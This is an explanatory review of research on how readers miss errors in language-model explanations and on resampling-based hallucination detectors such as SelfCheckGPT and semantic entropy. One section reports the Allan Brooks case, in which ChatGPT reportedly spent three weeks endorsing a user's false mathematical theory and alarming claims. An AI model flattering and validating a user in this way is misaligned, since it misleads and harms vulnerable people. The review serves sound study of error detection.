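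Readers can point to the wrong words in a contradiction or an invention, but to spot an omission they have to notice that something is absent. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. Sometimes they would be right, so a few of the missed omissions may not have been serious flaws. Even so, omissions were the most common error when the researchers examined unaltered explanations from six models. Readers missed 27.5% of the omissions while still giving the verdict or the system a high rating, compared with 14.5% of the contradictions and 13.0% of the inventions.

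The bridge answer could mislead in this way if it reported the corrosion, the $400,000 quote and the eight weeks of work but left out the postponed vote. Every sentence would be true and grounded, but a resident would probably still conclude that the repair was going ahead.

Park's participants caught inventions two times in three, but they had both the picture and the description in front of them, so they could compare an invented detail with the source. A resident who has the bridge answer but not the minutes can't check "approved in March" this way, and the experiment gives no reason to think such a reader would catch it as often. The rate for contradictions doesn't need this qualification.

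### Disagreement and tone

Half of the chains in this experiment ended in the verdict that matched the label in the original collection of scenarios, and half in the opposite one. Readers mostly sided with the labels. On sound chains, their agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 when the verdict matched and 2.5 when it did not. The verdict also changed how many errors they reported:

| Chain of reasoning | Flagged, verdict matches label | Flagged, verdict opposes label |
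|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |

When readers disagreed with the verdict, they caught far more of the contradictions but also raised far more false alarms. The gap between contradictory and sound chains was 51 points in one case and 55 in the other, so disagreement mainly made people readier to object and did little to help them tell good reasoning from bad. Some of the false alarms may have been fair. The labels record what most annotators thought about a moral question, and a reader who rejects the verdict may have found a doubtful premise in the "sound" chain.

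A reader's objection to a welcome text therefore deserves more weight than the same reader's objection to an unwelcome one. If 5% of chains contained a contradiction and the rest were sound, about 42% of the flags on welcome texts would be right, compared with 14% of the flags on unwelcome ones. Readers also miss the most in welcome texts. Park and colleagues propose, but did not test, auditing a text more closely when the reader disagrees with the model. Such audits would concentrate on texts that readers already scrutinise and skip the ones they agree with.

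Participants who missed an error agreed with the chain and trusted it about as much as if it had been sound. Their ratings averaged 4.1 for agreement and 3.1 for trust, compared with 4.2 and 3.2 for sound chains. Ratings from those who flagged an error averaged 3.3 and 2.0.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by swapping individual words, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in a confident one. Readers flagged 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, although their trust in the system hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes readers less likely to detect errors.

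That conclusion may be too strong, because these percentages appear to include the sound chains. The percentages average 46%, close to the average over all four types of chain (48%) and well below the average over the three damaged types (58%). A confident tone may therefore have reduced all flags, including false alarms. The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that tone did hide some real errors. In either case, the wording changed what readers reported while the reasoning stayed the same, so tone, like narrative flow, is a surface feature that readers should discount.

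### Answers that the reader cannot check

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted readers who could follow a problem but not solve it. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each problem came with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

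The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument written afterwards in favour of the answer, or arguments both for and against it. In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
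|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and it raised acceptance of right answers by much more. The two best conditions tied on accuracy. These results do not support the paper's conclusions that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

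False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, so explanations are unlikely to have created it. Palod and colleagues attribute that group's result to the participants' limited knowledge of the subject matter. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups presumably knew no more.

The study is also too small to rank the conditions. Each group made about 200 judgements, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points. The best and worst groups are only 6.6 points apart. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgements, which are unlikely to be fully independent. The main advantage of the two-sided arguments is that people accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with the trace (46.9% against 54.0%).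 With about 100 judgements per group, that 7-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points. Showing both sides may well help, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

The overall accuracy is a safer finding. Even with money at stake and the best help on offer, participants misjudged about four answers in ten, compared with five in ten for random guessing.

Knowing the subject made more difference than any explanation. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. When shown only the answer, they judged 80% of cases correctly if they had said they knew the solution and 47% if they had said they could not solve the problem. For problems they said they could not solve, the full trace raised accuracy to 59% and two-sided arguments raised it to 57%. These subgroups are small, but the pattern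 makes sense because readers who can solve a problem check the answer against their own, while others have to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

Whether an explanation seemed helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full trace only 57% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right in 67%. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a reader who feels lost in a trace may have reason to doubt the answer, but one who finds it helpful has much less reason to believe the answer.

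### Warnings and search results

Developers can easily add a general warning to a model's output. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested one modelled on the notice that ChatGPT displayed in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions in three ways: truthfully, with a subtle fabrication and with an obvious one. The truthful answer to one question was white. The subtle fabrication was pale violet, and the obvious one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies were keeping this secret.

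Each of 419 participants rated 18 answers from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). About half saw a warning with every answer that responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, people without the warning caught 25.3% of the subtle fabrications and 48.4% of the obvious ones. People with the warning caught 31.8% and 57.4%.

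The warning hardly changed the ratings of truthful answers, which averaged about 4 in both groups. So, unlike the unwelcome verdict in Park's experiment, it did not simply make readers suspicious of everything. The warning was the same for true and false answers, so readers could not have used it to tell which ones to doubt. It may have prompted them to compare the answers with what they already knew, which would help only where they knew something relevant. The effect was small, at 0.16 points on the five-point scale for subtle fabrications and 0.26 for obvious ones, and people were no less willing to "like" or share the false answers.

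Nahar and colleagues point out that someone clicking at random would catch 40% of the fabrications, so people did worse than chance on the subtle ones. This shows that people tend to believe what they read, more than that they can't see any difference. Without the warning, participants rated truthful answers 4.0 on average, subtle fabrications 3.3 and obvious ones 2.6. These averages are in the right order, but most subtle fabrications did not seem false enough for participants to say so.

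A warning tells the reader to check but supplies nothing to check against. In a follow-up with 560 people, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, added search results. Participants rated nine answers each, written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw the answers alone, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third ran the searches themselves from a query that the researchers had typed in and that they could change. The average ratings were:

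| | Truthful | Subtle fabrication | Obvious fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| With three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| With the reader's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered belief in false answers by about the same amount, but only people's own searches raised belief in true ones. About 91% of the results in each group contained a correct answer, so the quality of the results doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people discount evidence a system supplies in its own favour, but not evidence it supplies against itself, because they suspect it of confirming itself.

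The ratings of subtle fabrications are more worrying. Readers gave them an average of about 3.4, still on the believing side of the scale, even though a correct answer was usually on the screen. Having a source available evidently doesn't mean readers will use it to check a particular word. Readers of the bridge answer could have the minutes open beside it and still pass over the March sentence, especially if they were looking at the cost figures.

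The search results also lowered people's overall rating of the model, from 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5 in both search groups. A developer who helps users find errors may therefore end up with less satisfied users, though nobody in this experiment had a personal reason to want the right answer.

### What happens when a reader misses an error

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in the brain that readers feel uneasy about errors they fail to identify. They showed 27 people a picture for six seconds and then a sentence about it, one word at a time, and asked whether the two matched. A small Qwen model had written the sentences, half of which contained a made-up detail, such as an object that was not in the picture, a wrong number or a wrong relation between two things.

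Participants correctly judged 84.3% of whole sentences, counting both sound and false ones. Their accuracy on sentences containing an invention was between 86% and 91%, depending on the type, which implies that they wrongly rejected about a fifth of the sound sentences. They did far better than participants in any of the question-and-answer experiments, but their task was much easier. They had just seen the picture, each sentence made only a few claims, and judging it required no special knowledge.

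Electrodes on the scalp recorded participants' brain activity as each word appeared. When people caught an invention, the false word produced a stronger response than a correct word, beginning about a tenth of a second after the word appeared and continuing through the later stages associated with working out meaning. When people missed an invention, the researchers found no difference in response. Statistical models trained on the recordings distinguished caught inventions from correct words with an AUROC of 0.80–0.94, but the AUROC for missed inventions stayed close to 0.5.

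The absence of a signal is weaker evidence than its presence because each participant missed only about seven of the 60 false sentences, too few for the study to detect a small effect. The recordings also don't show whether the early response helped people notice the error or was part of noticing it. Still, they don't support the idea that readers have a gut feeling about errors they don't consciously notice.

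Users' own accounts have a related limitation, because people can describe only the errors they noticed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure participants said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Among those who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. A survey like this will overrepresent crude mistakes, and its respondents may come to believe that hallucinations usually look bad.

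### Why short texts flatter the reader

None of these experiments used a long text in which the model loses the thread partway through, and there are several reasons to expect readers to do worse on one.

One reason is that readers can work out the answers to many test items themselves. In *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 18 people each read, as plain text, one of three reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for short problems. One problem was to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Of the 18 participants, 17 correctly judged whether the model's answer was right. Felder and colleagues attribute this to the easy problems, and anyone can solve the clip problem by adding 48 and 24 without reading the trace.

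The same readers understood the reasoning itself less well. Their estimates of how much of the plain-text trace the model had spent checking its work were typically off by about 15 percentage points. Only 11 of the 18 correctly identified the step at which the model became confident in its answer. In the trace for a history question, 88% of the steps were checks and revisions, and readers will be tempted to skim pages of these. One participant admitted missing useful things in such traces "because I just give up on reading it". In Palod's study, participants were expected to take 20 minutes for eight difficult problems and the questionnaires. That leaves at most two and a half minutes per problem, so they are unlikely to have read many of the full traces closely.

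Better presentation helps with some of this. Felder's team had a second model divide the trace into labelled phases with short summaries, which readers could expand to see the original text. People then described the model's strategy more accurately and found the work easier. They did not get better at judging the answer, but with 17 of 18 already right, they had almost no room to improve. The team did not plant any errors, so it is unclear whether the summaries would help readers notice a break in the reasoning or hide it from them.

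Every participant in the experiments also had to judge whether something was correct, and bad items were common. Half of the answers in Palod's study were wrong, as were two-thirds of those in both of Nahar's. Someone reading a report to learn about a bridge has a different purpose, may have read twenty sound reports before it, and isn't asked after each paragraph whether it contains an error.

A longer text also produces more false alarms. Suppose a reader judges each of the 40 passages in a report as Park's participants judged a chain of reasoning. One passage leaves out a necessary step and the other 39 are sound. At the rates in that experiment, the reader has a 39% chance of flagging the bad passage and will also flag about six sound ones. Checking the flagged passages against the sources takes time, and a reader who finds nothing wrong with the first few may stop checking.

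The most important difference is how the error fits the text around it. Park and colleagues damaged one sentence in a chain of reasoning and left most of the others unchanged, so a contradiction stood out against the sound reasoning. In a text that has drifted, the later sentences fit the false one, so the text may contain no contradictions, which are the errors readers catch most often.

But a false sentence with many consequences gives the reader many chances to notice the error. A head teacher who passes over the March sentence may well stop at the date for writing to parents, knowing that nobody has told the school about a closure. Crowd workers paid a few dollars per experiment are also a poor substitute for an engineer who knows the bridge. Palod's results for people who knew the solution suggest that such an expert would do much better, at least on the parts of the report within their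 own field.

### Three weeks of false mathematics

The case of Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, shows how long a person can believe text that has lost touch with the facts. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts that for three weeks in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had him convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours (Fortune, 2025). Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, also came to believe from the chatbot's replies that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger and that everything depended on what he did next.

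Brooks was in a worse position than the participants in any of the experiments. He evidently could not check the mathematics himself, like Palod's participants when they could not solve a problem. The replies also kept endorsing his ideas, and Park's readers raised the fewest objections to conclusions they agreed with. And he was reading a single conversation in which each new claim could build on hundreds of earlier ones.

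Brooks's doubts began outside the text, when no one responded to him (Michigan Public, 2026). He then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's chatbot Gemini, which eventually told him that they were not possible. Gemini had the advantage of working from what Brooks brought to it, without three weeks of mutual encouragement in its prefix. GPT-4o had a similar advantage in Laban and colleagues' experiment when no long conversation came before its instructions.

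Gemini's fresh start may have mattered more than any special resistance to delusion. 404 Media describes a study of how chatbots respond to someone who shows signs of delusion. Gemini and Grok performed worst, and the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest. The safer models became more cautious as the conversations went on, so a long conversation does not have to draw a model further into a delusion. The study may have used different versions from the ones Brooks consulted, and one man's experience is not a controlled comparison.

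After hearing from Gemini, Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which acknowledged that none of it had been real. He was badly shaken and is now in therapy. ChatGPT's admission was weaker evidence about the mathematics than Gemini's answer, because it came only after Brooks had changed his mind. ChatGPT had agreed with him for three weeks and may have been agreeing with him again.

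## Asking the model again and measuring disagreement

Brooks tested ChatGPT's claims by taking them to a chatbot that had no part in the conversation. An observer can run a similar test with the model that wrote the text by giving it the original prompt again and comparing the two answers.

Comparing answers is useful if a model that is inventing an answer invents a different one each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why this should often happen. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because its training text probably mentioned Messi many times, so nearly every sample continues the same way. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, so two samples will probably name different ones.

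This assumption can fail in two ways. A model may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, which the next section covers. Its answers may also differ without being wrong, for example because the question has several right answers. If a resident asks ten times for "a problem with the bridge repair", some answers may mention the corrosion and others the postponed vote, and both are in the minutes.

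### Voting and SelfCheckGPT

Repeated sampling began as a way to improve answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out many solutions to the same problem, then took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. In a problem about selling eggs, for example, a solution that ended with nine eggs at $2 each counted as one vote for 18. With 40 solutions per problem, Google's PaLM got 74.4% of a set of school mathematics problems right, compared with 56.5% when it wrote one solution by greedy decoding.

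The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the solution. After adjusting for length, this made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong. The useful information was in how many solutions agreed, which an observer can count without seeing any probabilities.

Voting needs final answers that a program can match exactly, such as a number or the letter of an option. Two accounts of a council meeting will rarely match word for word, even if they agree on every fact.

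Manakul and colleagues adapted the idea to prose. They had GPT-3 write 238 short Wikipedia-style passages at temperature 0, then 20 more passages on each subject at temperature 1. They scored each sentence in the first passage by how badly it fitted the other 20. They computed this score in five ways, including similarity of wording and a classifier that recognises contradictions. In the simplest version, the researchers ask a language model, yes or no, whether each new passage supports the sentence, and the score is the share of "no" answers. If 18 of 20 new accounts of the council meeting don't support the March sentence, it scores 0.9.

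Human annotators judged 73% of GPT-3's 1,908 sentences to be at least partly false, so flagging sentences at random would have had a precision of 73%. Flagging them by GPT-3's own token probabilities raised the average precision across all thresholds to 83%. SelfCheckGPT did considerably better using the text alone. Precision would be lower on current models because their sentences are false much less often.

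The yes-or-no version can make a true detail in the first passage look invented if the other passages happen to leave it out, which matters in long texts. The contradiction classifier doesn't fully solve this problem. Its score is the probability of contradiction divided by the combined probability of contradiction and support. When a passage doesn't mention the detail, both probabilities may be tiny, and the score then means little.

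### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking a specific question and comparing short answers by meaning. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question. The researchers drew ten, at temperature 1.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Compute how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

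The second step relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "The council will vote in June" and "The vote takes place in June" pass this test. "The vote is on 10 June" entails "The vote is in June", but the reverse doesn't hold, so those two go into separate groups. The comparison includes the question as context, so "June" alone can match a full sentence.

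Another language model judges entailment. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. A program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers that all mean the same thing need 9 comparisons, and ten that all differ need 45. Each comparison may need two checks, one in each direction, so ten answers can need up to 90 checks.

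The third step uses the formula for entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. In the full version, the share comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group, adjusted for length and rescaled to add up to 1. Discrete semantic entropy, the version for an observer who has only text, uses counts, so a group with seven of ten answers has a share of 0.7. With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats.

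| Sizes of the groups | Sum | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 0.80 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 1.28 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10 × 0.230 | 2.30 |

The second row could come from asking when the council decides on the bridge money and getting June seven times, March twice and April once.

The result depends heavily on how the program groups the answers. The researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups, so a model that knew the answer looked uncertain. The program can also group answers that should be kept apart. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues describe it treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same, although the question asked which of the two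 encephalitis inflames. They recommend checking some real examples before relying on the method.

Entropy is also a score for the question, not for any particular answer. In the second row of the table, "June" and "March" both have a score of 0.80. If nine of ten answers are June and the tenth, in the resident's report, is March, the entropy is only 0.33, even though the other nine all contradict the report. Someone checking an existing text should therefore also count how many of the new answers agree with it, as SelfCheckGPT does.

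### Choosing a threshold

To see what moving the threshold costs, suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and an observer draws ten more answers to each. In this invented example, the new answers always split in one of three ways:

| Sizes of the groups | Entropy | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 20 | 6 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 6 | 10 |

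A threshold of 1.0 flags 16 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Recall is 50%, the false-alarm rate is 7.5% and precision is about 63%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 80%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 32.5% and precision falls to 38%. The observer catches six more errors but also raises 20 more false alarms. No threshold above zero catches the four wrong answers that the model repeated every time.

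A system could also withhold the flagged answers. The accuracy of the remaining answers would rise from 80% to 88% with the higher threshold and to 93% with the lower one. But the lower threshold would leave users without an answer to 42 of 100 questions, 26 of which the model had answered correctly. Which threshold is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

An observer who doesn't know the right answers can't compute these rates. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) sets a threshold from the scores alone, using the cut that leaves the scores on each side closest to that side's average. This separates high entropy from low, but it doesn't guarantee that the high scores belong to wrong answers. The threshold also doesn't carry over to a different number of samples, because the highest possible entropy is 2.30 with ten answers and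 1.39 with four.

### How well it detected errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, all now old: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral. They used 400 test questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and collection, about the same as in the invented example above.

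They compared it with three other detectors:

- Entropy computed from exact wordings, without grouping by meaning, scored 0.691.
- P(True) scored 0.698. This method shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether one of them is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. The prompt also contained up to 20 examples with known outcomes.
- A classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer was right scored 0.687.

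The first of these detectors works in much the same way except for the grouping by meaning, which therefore accounts for about a tenth of a point of AUROC.

The models answered from memory in these tests. Some of the collections include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left these out because the models would have made too few errors to study. When Kossen and colleagues put the passages back for Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. If a resident pastes in the council minutes, the model will likewise make fewer errors, but an AUROC for answers from memory is weak evidence about how well resampling catches the errors that remain.

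Results on somewhat newer models are similar. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports scores for GPT-4o on five sets of short questions. A detector that looked for contradictions between samples had AUROCs of 0.70–0.83. A detector that used only the token probabilities of a single answer had AUROCs of 0.62–0.84 and did at least as well on four of the five sets. For short answers, then, resampling mostly makes up for not having the token probabilities.

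### Reducing the cost

Farquhar and colleagues say in the blog post that about five answers are enough, and that generating and comparing them takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. Gal says in the University of Oxford's announcement that the extra computation is well worth it where reliability matters. That is usually true for one question, but the computation grows quickly when a monitor checks every claim in a long text.

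Drawing fewer answers makes the count unreliable. If a model's answers split 70%, 20% and 10% among three meanings, two samples will agree 54% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero. Five samples will all agree only 17% of the time.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) corrects for this with Bayesian statistics. The method starts with a prior over the possible distributions of the model's answers, updates it with each sample, and averages the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. Suppose there are three possible meanings and every distribution over them is equally likely at first. Two matching answers then give an estimate of 0.78 nats and two different ones give 0.88, which are close because two samples are weak evidence. Calculating entropy directly from the sample counts gives 0 and 0.69.

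The method also uses token probabilities. If the answer "It's Paris" has a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.9. The method keeps sampling while the estimate is uncertain, so harder questions get more answers. With all these parts, it matched the 2024 method's AUROC using 59% as many samples.

They also tested fixed numbers of samples on Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and a 2025 Mistral model, using four collections of questions. The averages over the 12 combinations are:

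| | Two answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian, with token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.78 |

An observer without token probabilities can't expect the same benefit. Two answers either match or differ, and both methods score a differing pair as more suspicious, so the Bayesian correction alone can't change the ranking. The gain from 0.68 to 0.75 must come from the probabilities, and Ciosek and colleagues describe using them as key to their results. An observer with only text can still copy the flexible number of samples, for example by stopping after five if they all agree and drawing more if they don't.

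Some methods avoid resampling altogether. The one that takes the least compute, included in the detector benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026), is to ask the model how confident it is. This helps only if the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a stand-in model to imitate the original's likely answers and measures the stand-in's uncertainty instead. Its average AUROC was 18.2% higher than that of the best competing method that used only text. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues found that a stand-in without such training did noticeably worse than GPT-3's own probabilities, so the training probably matters.

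Researchers who can see a model's hidden states can also use those to detect errors. Kossen and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the hidden states whether semantic entropy would be high. The probe adds very little computation because it needs only one answer, or none if it reads the states just before the model starts writing. On new kinds of question, it detected errors less well than resampling. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found that classifiers trained on model internals did better than both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in five languages. But these classifiers had learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question in the same language, and they did much worse when trained on English and tested on other languages. Hidden states therefore seem most useful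 to someone who already has many checked examples of the same task.

### Checking a long text claim by claim

Two versions of a long text may agree on some claims and differ on others, so the text has no single meaning to compare. Regenerating the text sentence by sentence doesn't work well either. After the same opening, one sample may go on to a person's family and another to their career. The samples then differ in the order of the facts, even if the model would state each fact consistently.

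Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim would answer, three in each of two attempts.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. A program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
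5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The prompt for the second step includes an instruction to leave the claim's own facts out of the questions, because a question that contained "March" would make the model more likely to answer "March". If more than half of the new answers are that the information is unknown or unavailable, the program assigns the highest possible entropy.

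For the claim "The council approved the funding in March", the results might look like this:

| Question | New answers | Groups, with the original | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the council decide on the money? | June; June; June | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| What has the council decided? | To wait; to wait; to approve it | 2, 2 | 0.69 |
| How far has the funding got? | Awaiting a vote; awaiting a vote; with the engineer | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
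| What must happen before work starts? | A vote; a vote; a vote | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| Who decides on the money? | The council; the council; the council | 4 | 0 |
| What is the money for? | The bridge; the bridge; the bridge | 4 | 0 |

The average is 0.48. The last two questions are about parts of the claim that nobody doubts, and without them the average would be 0.71. Farquhar and colleagues report that poorly aimed questions are the main source of errors in the procedure.

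In the table, the second question gets a higher entropy than the first, although one of its new answers supports the claim and none of the first question's do. As with the single report that said March, this happens because entropy measures disagreement in general. Three answers that agree with each other lower it even when they all contradict the text.

Each claim takes 20 calls to a model, 2 to write the questions and 18 to answer them, so a text with 50 claims takes 1,000 calls, plus one to list the claims. The 300 questions also need between 1,800 and 3,600 entailment checks if the program checks both directions every time, although a small specialised model can do these. Every call about a claim includes the text up to that claim, which alone adds up to about a million tokens of input for a text of 2,000 tokens.

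The researchers tested the procedure on GPT-4's short biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True). But when the 20% of answers each method rated most suspicious were removed, the remaining answers were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with semantic entropy. With only 45 false claims, the comparison is rough.

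When the monitor tests the March claim, the earlier text included in the prompt is still sound, so the new answers can contradict the claim. When it tests "work can start in April", the prompt already includes the claim that the council approved the money, so the new answers will tend to fit. The procedure might therefore flag the first false claim but not the later claims about the closure, the detour and the letter to parents. That would help someone find where the drift began, but the number of flags would understate how much of the text is wrong. The GPT-4 biographies had about seven claims each, too few to show whether this happens in practice.

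### When the samples share a false start

Sampling whole texts again can also miss an error, because the new samples may repeat it. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a complete life to match. Several sampled biographies made the same mistake and were very similar, but the model gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession separately.

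Their method combines the two kinds of test. It samples five long answers, splits them into claims and counts how many of the samples support each claim. It then writes up to three questions per claim and has the model answer them in a separate session, without the earlier text. The model also estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and everything before it. A claim that fails this test makes the claims after it more suspicious, by an amount that shrinks with distance. (As printed, the final formula gives an uncertainty of zero to a claim that no sample supports, which is presumably a slip.)

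Fan and colleagues tested six models on biographies and on a wider range of topics, using Wikipedia to label the claims. The average AUROCs were:

| | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Full method | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The separate questions helped slightly. For GPT-4o, the gain over the simple count was 0.016 on biographies and 0.028 on other topics. Passing suspicion on to later claims contributed less than 0.01 on average. Either few of the errors in these texts came from the same earlier mistake, or the method misses many that did, so these results don't show how common the problem in the example is.

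The simple count did well for a method that needs no questions. It was also much better than measures based on token probabilities, which averaged 0.62–0.65 on biographies and 0.53–0.55 on other topics for the five models that provided them. The two approaches had been about equal on GPT-4o's short answers. In a long text, many tokens are uncertain only because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, so an observer with only the text may lose little by not seeing the probabilities.

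The method used about 47% more tokens than an earlier one that compares claims with samples. In the GPT-4o tests, it needed about 340 short answers per 50 claims, compared with 900 in the 2024 procedure. Each answer also takes less compute because it is generated without the earlier text. For the bridge report, however, the separate session would have to include the minutes. Without them, the model would have no information about the council, and its answers would vary whether the claims were true or false.

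### What splitting a text loses

Splitting a text into claims removes the connections between them. Suppose the bridge answer included the sentence "The council postponed its vote because the contractor's quote was too high." A model might split this into two claims, that the council postponed the vote and that the contractor gave a quote. Both are in the minutes and would get low entropy. The minutes give no reason for the postponement, so the "because" is invented, but no question tests it unless the list of claims includes it.

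A true digression into the bridge's Victorian history could get a low score for every claim. If the answer leaves out the postponed vote, there is no claim to ask about. Park and colleagues' readers also missed omissions more often than any other error, so this method does not make up for that weakness. Checking the new accounts for claims missing from the original answer might help. If nine of ten new accounts mention the postponed vote and the resident's report doesn't, the omission is easy to see. None of the experiments described here tested this.

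The same limitation applies to reasoning traces. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors that compare traces assess the reasoning or only the final answers. They sampled ten traces for each question from five models on four benchmarks, then replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. A detector that assesses reasoning should still pick out the traces that originally led to a wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every model on every benchmark.

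That result follows almost directly from the formula, because identical final answers form a single group, so the entropy is always zero. When the researchers deleted the sentences that announced the answer, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.80 on competition mathematics, depending on the model, but stayed at about 0.5 on graduate-level science questions. Differences between traces can therefore contain some information about errors, at least in mathematics, but agreement on a final answer is no evidence that the steps lead to it.

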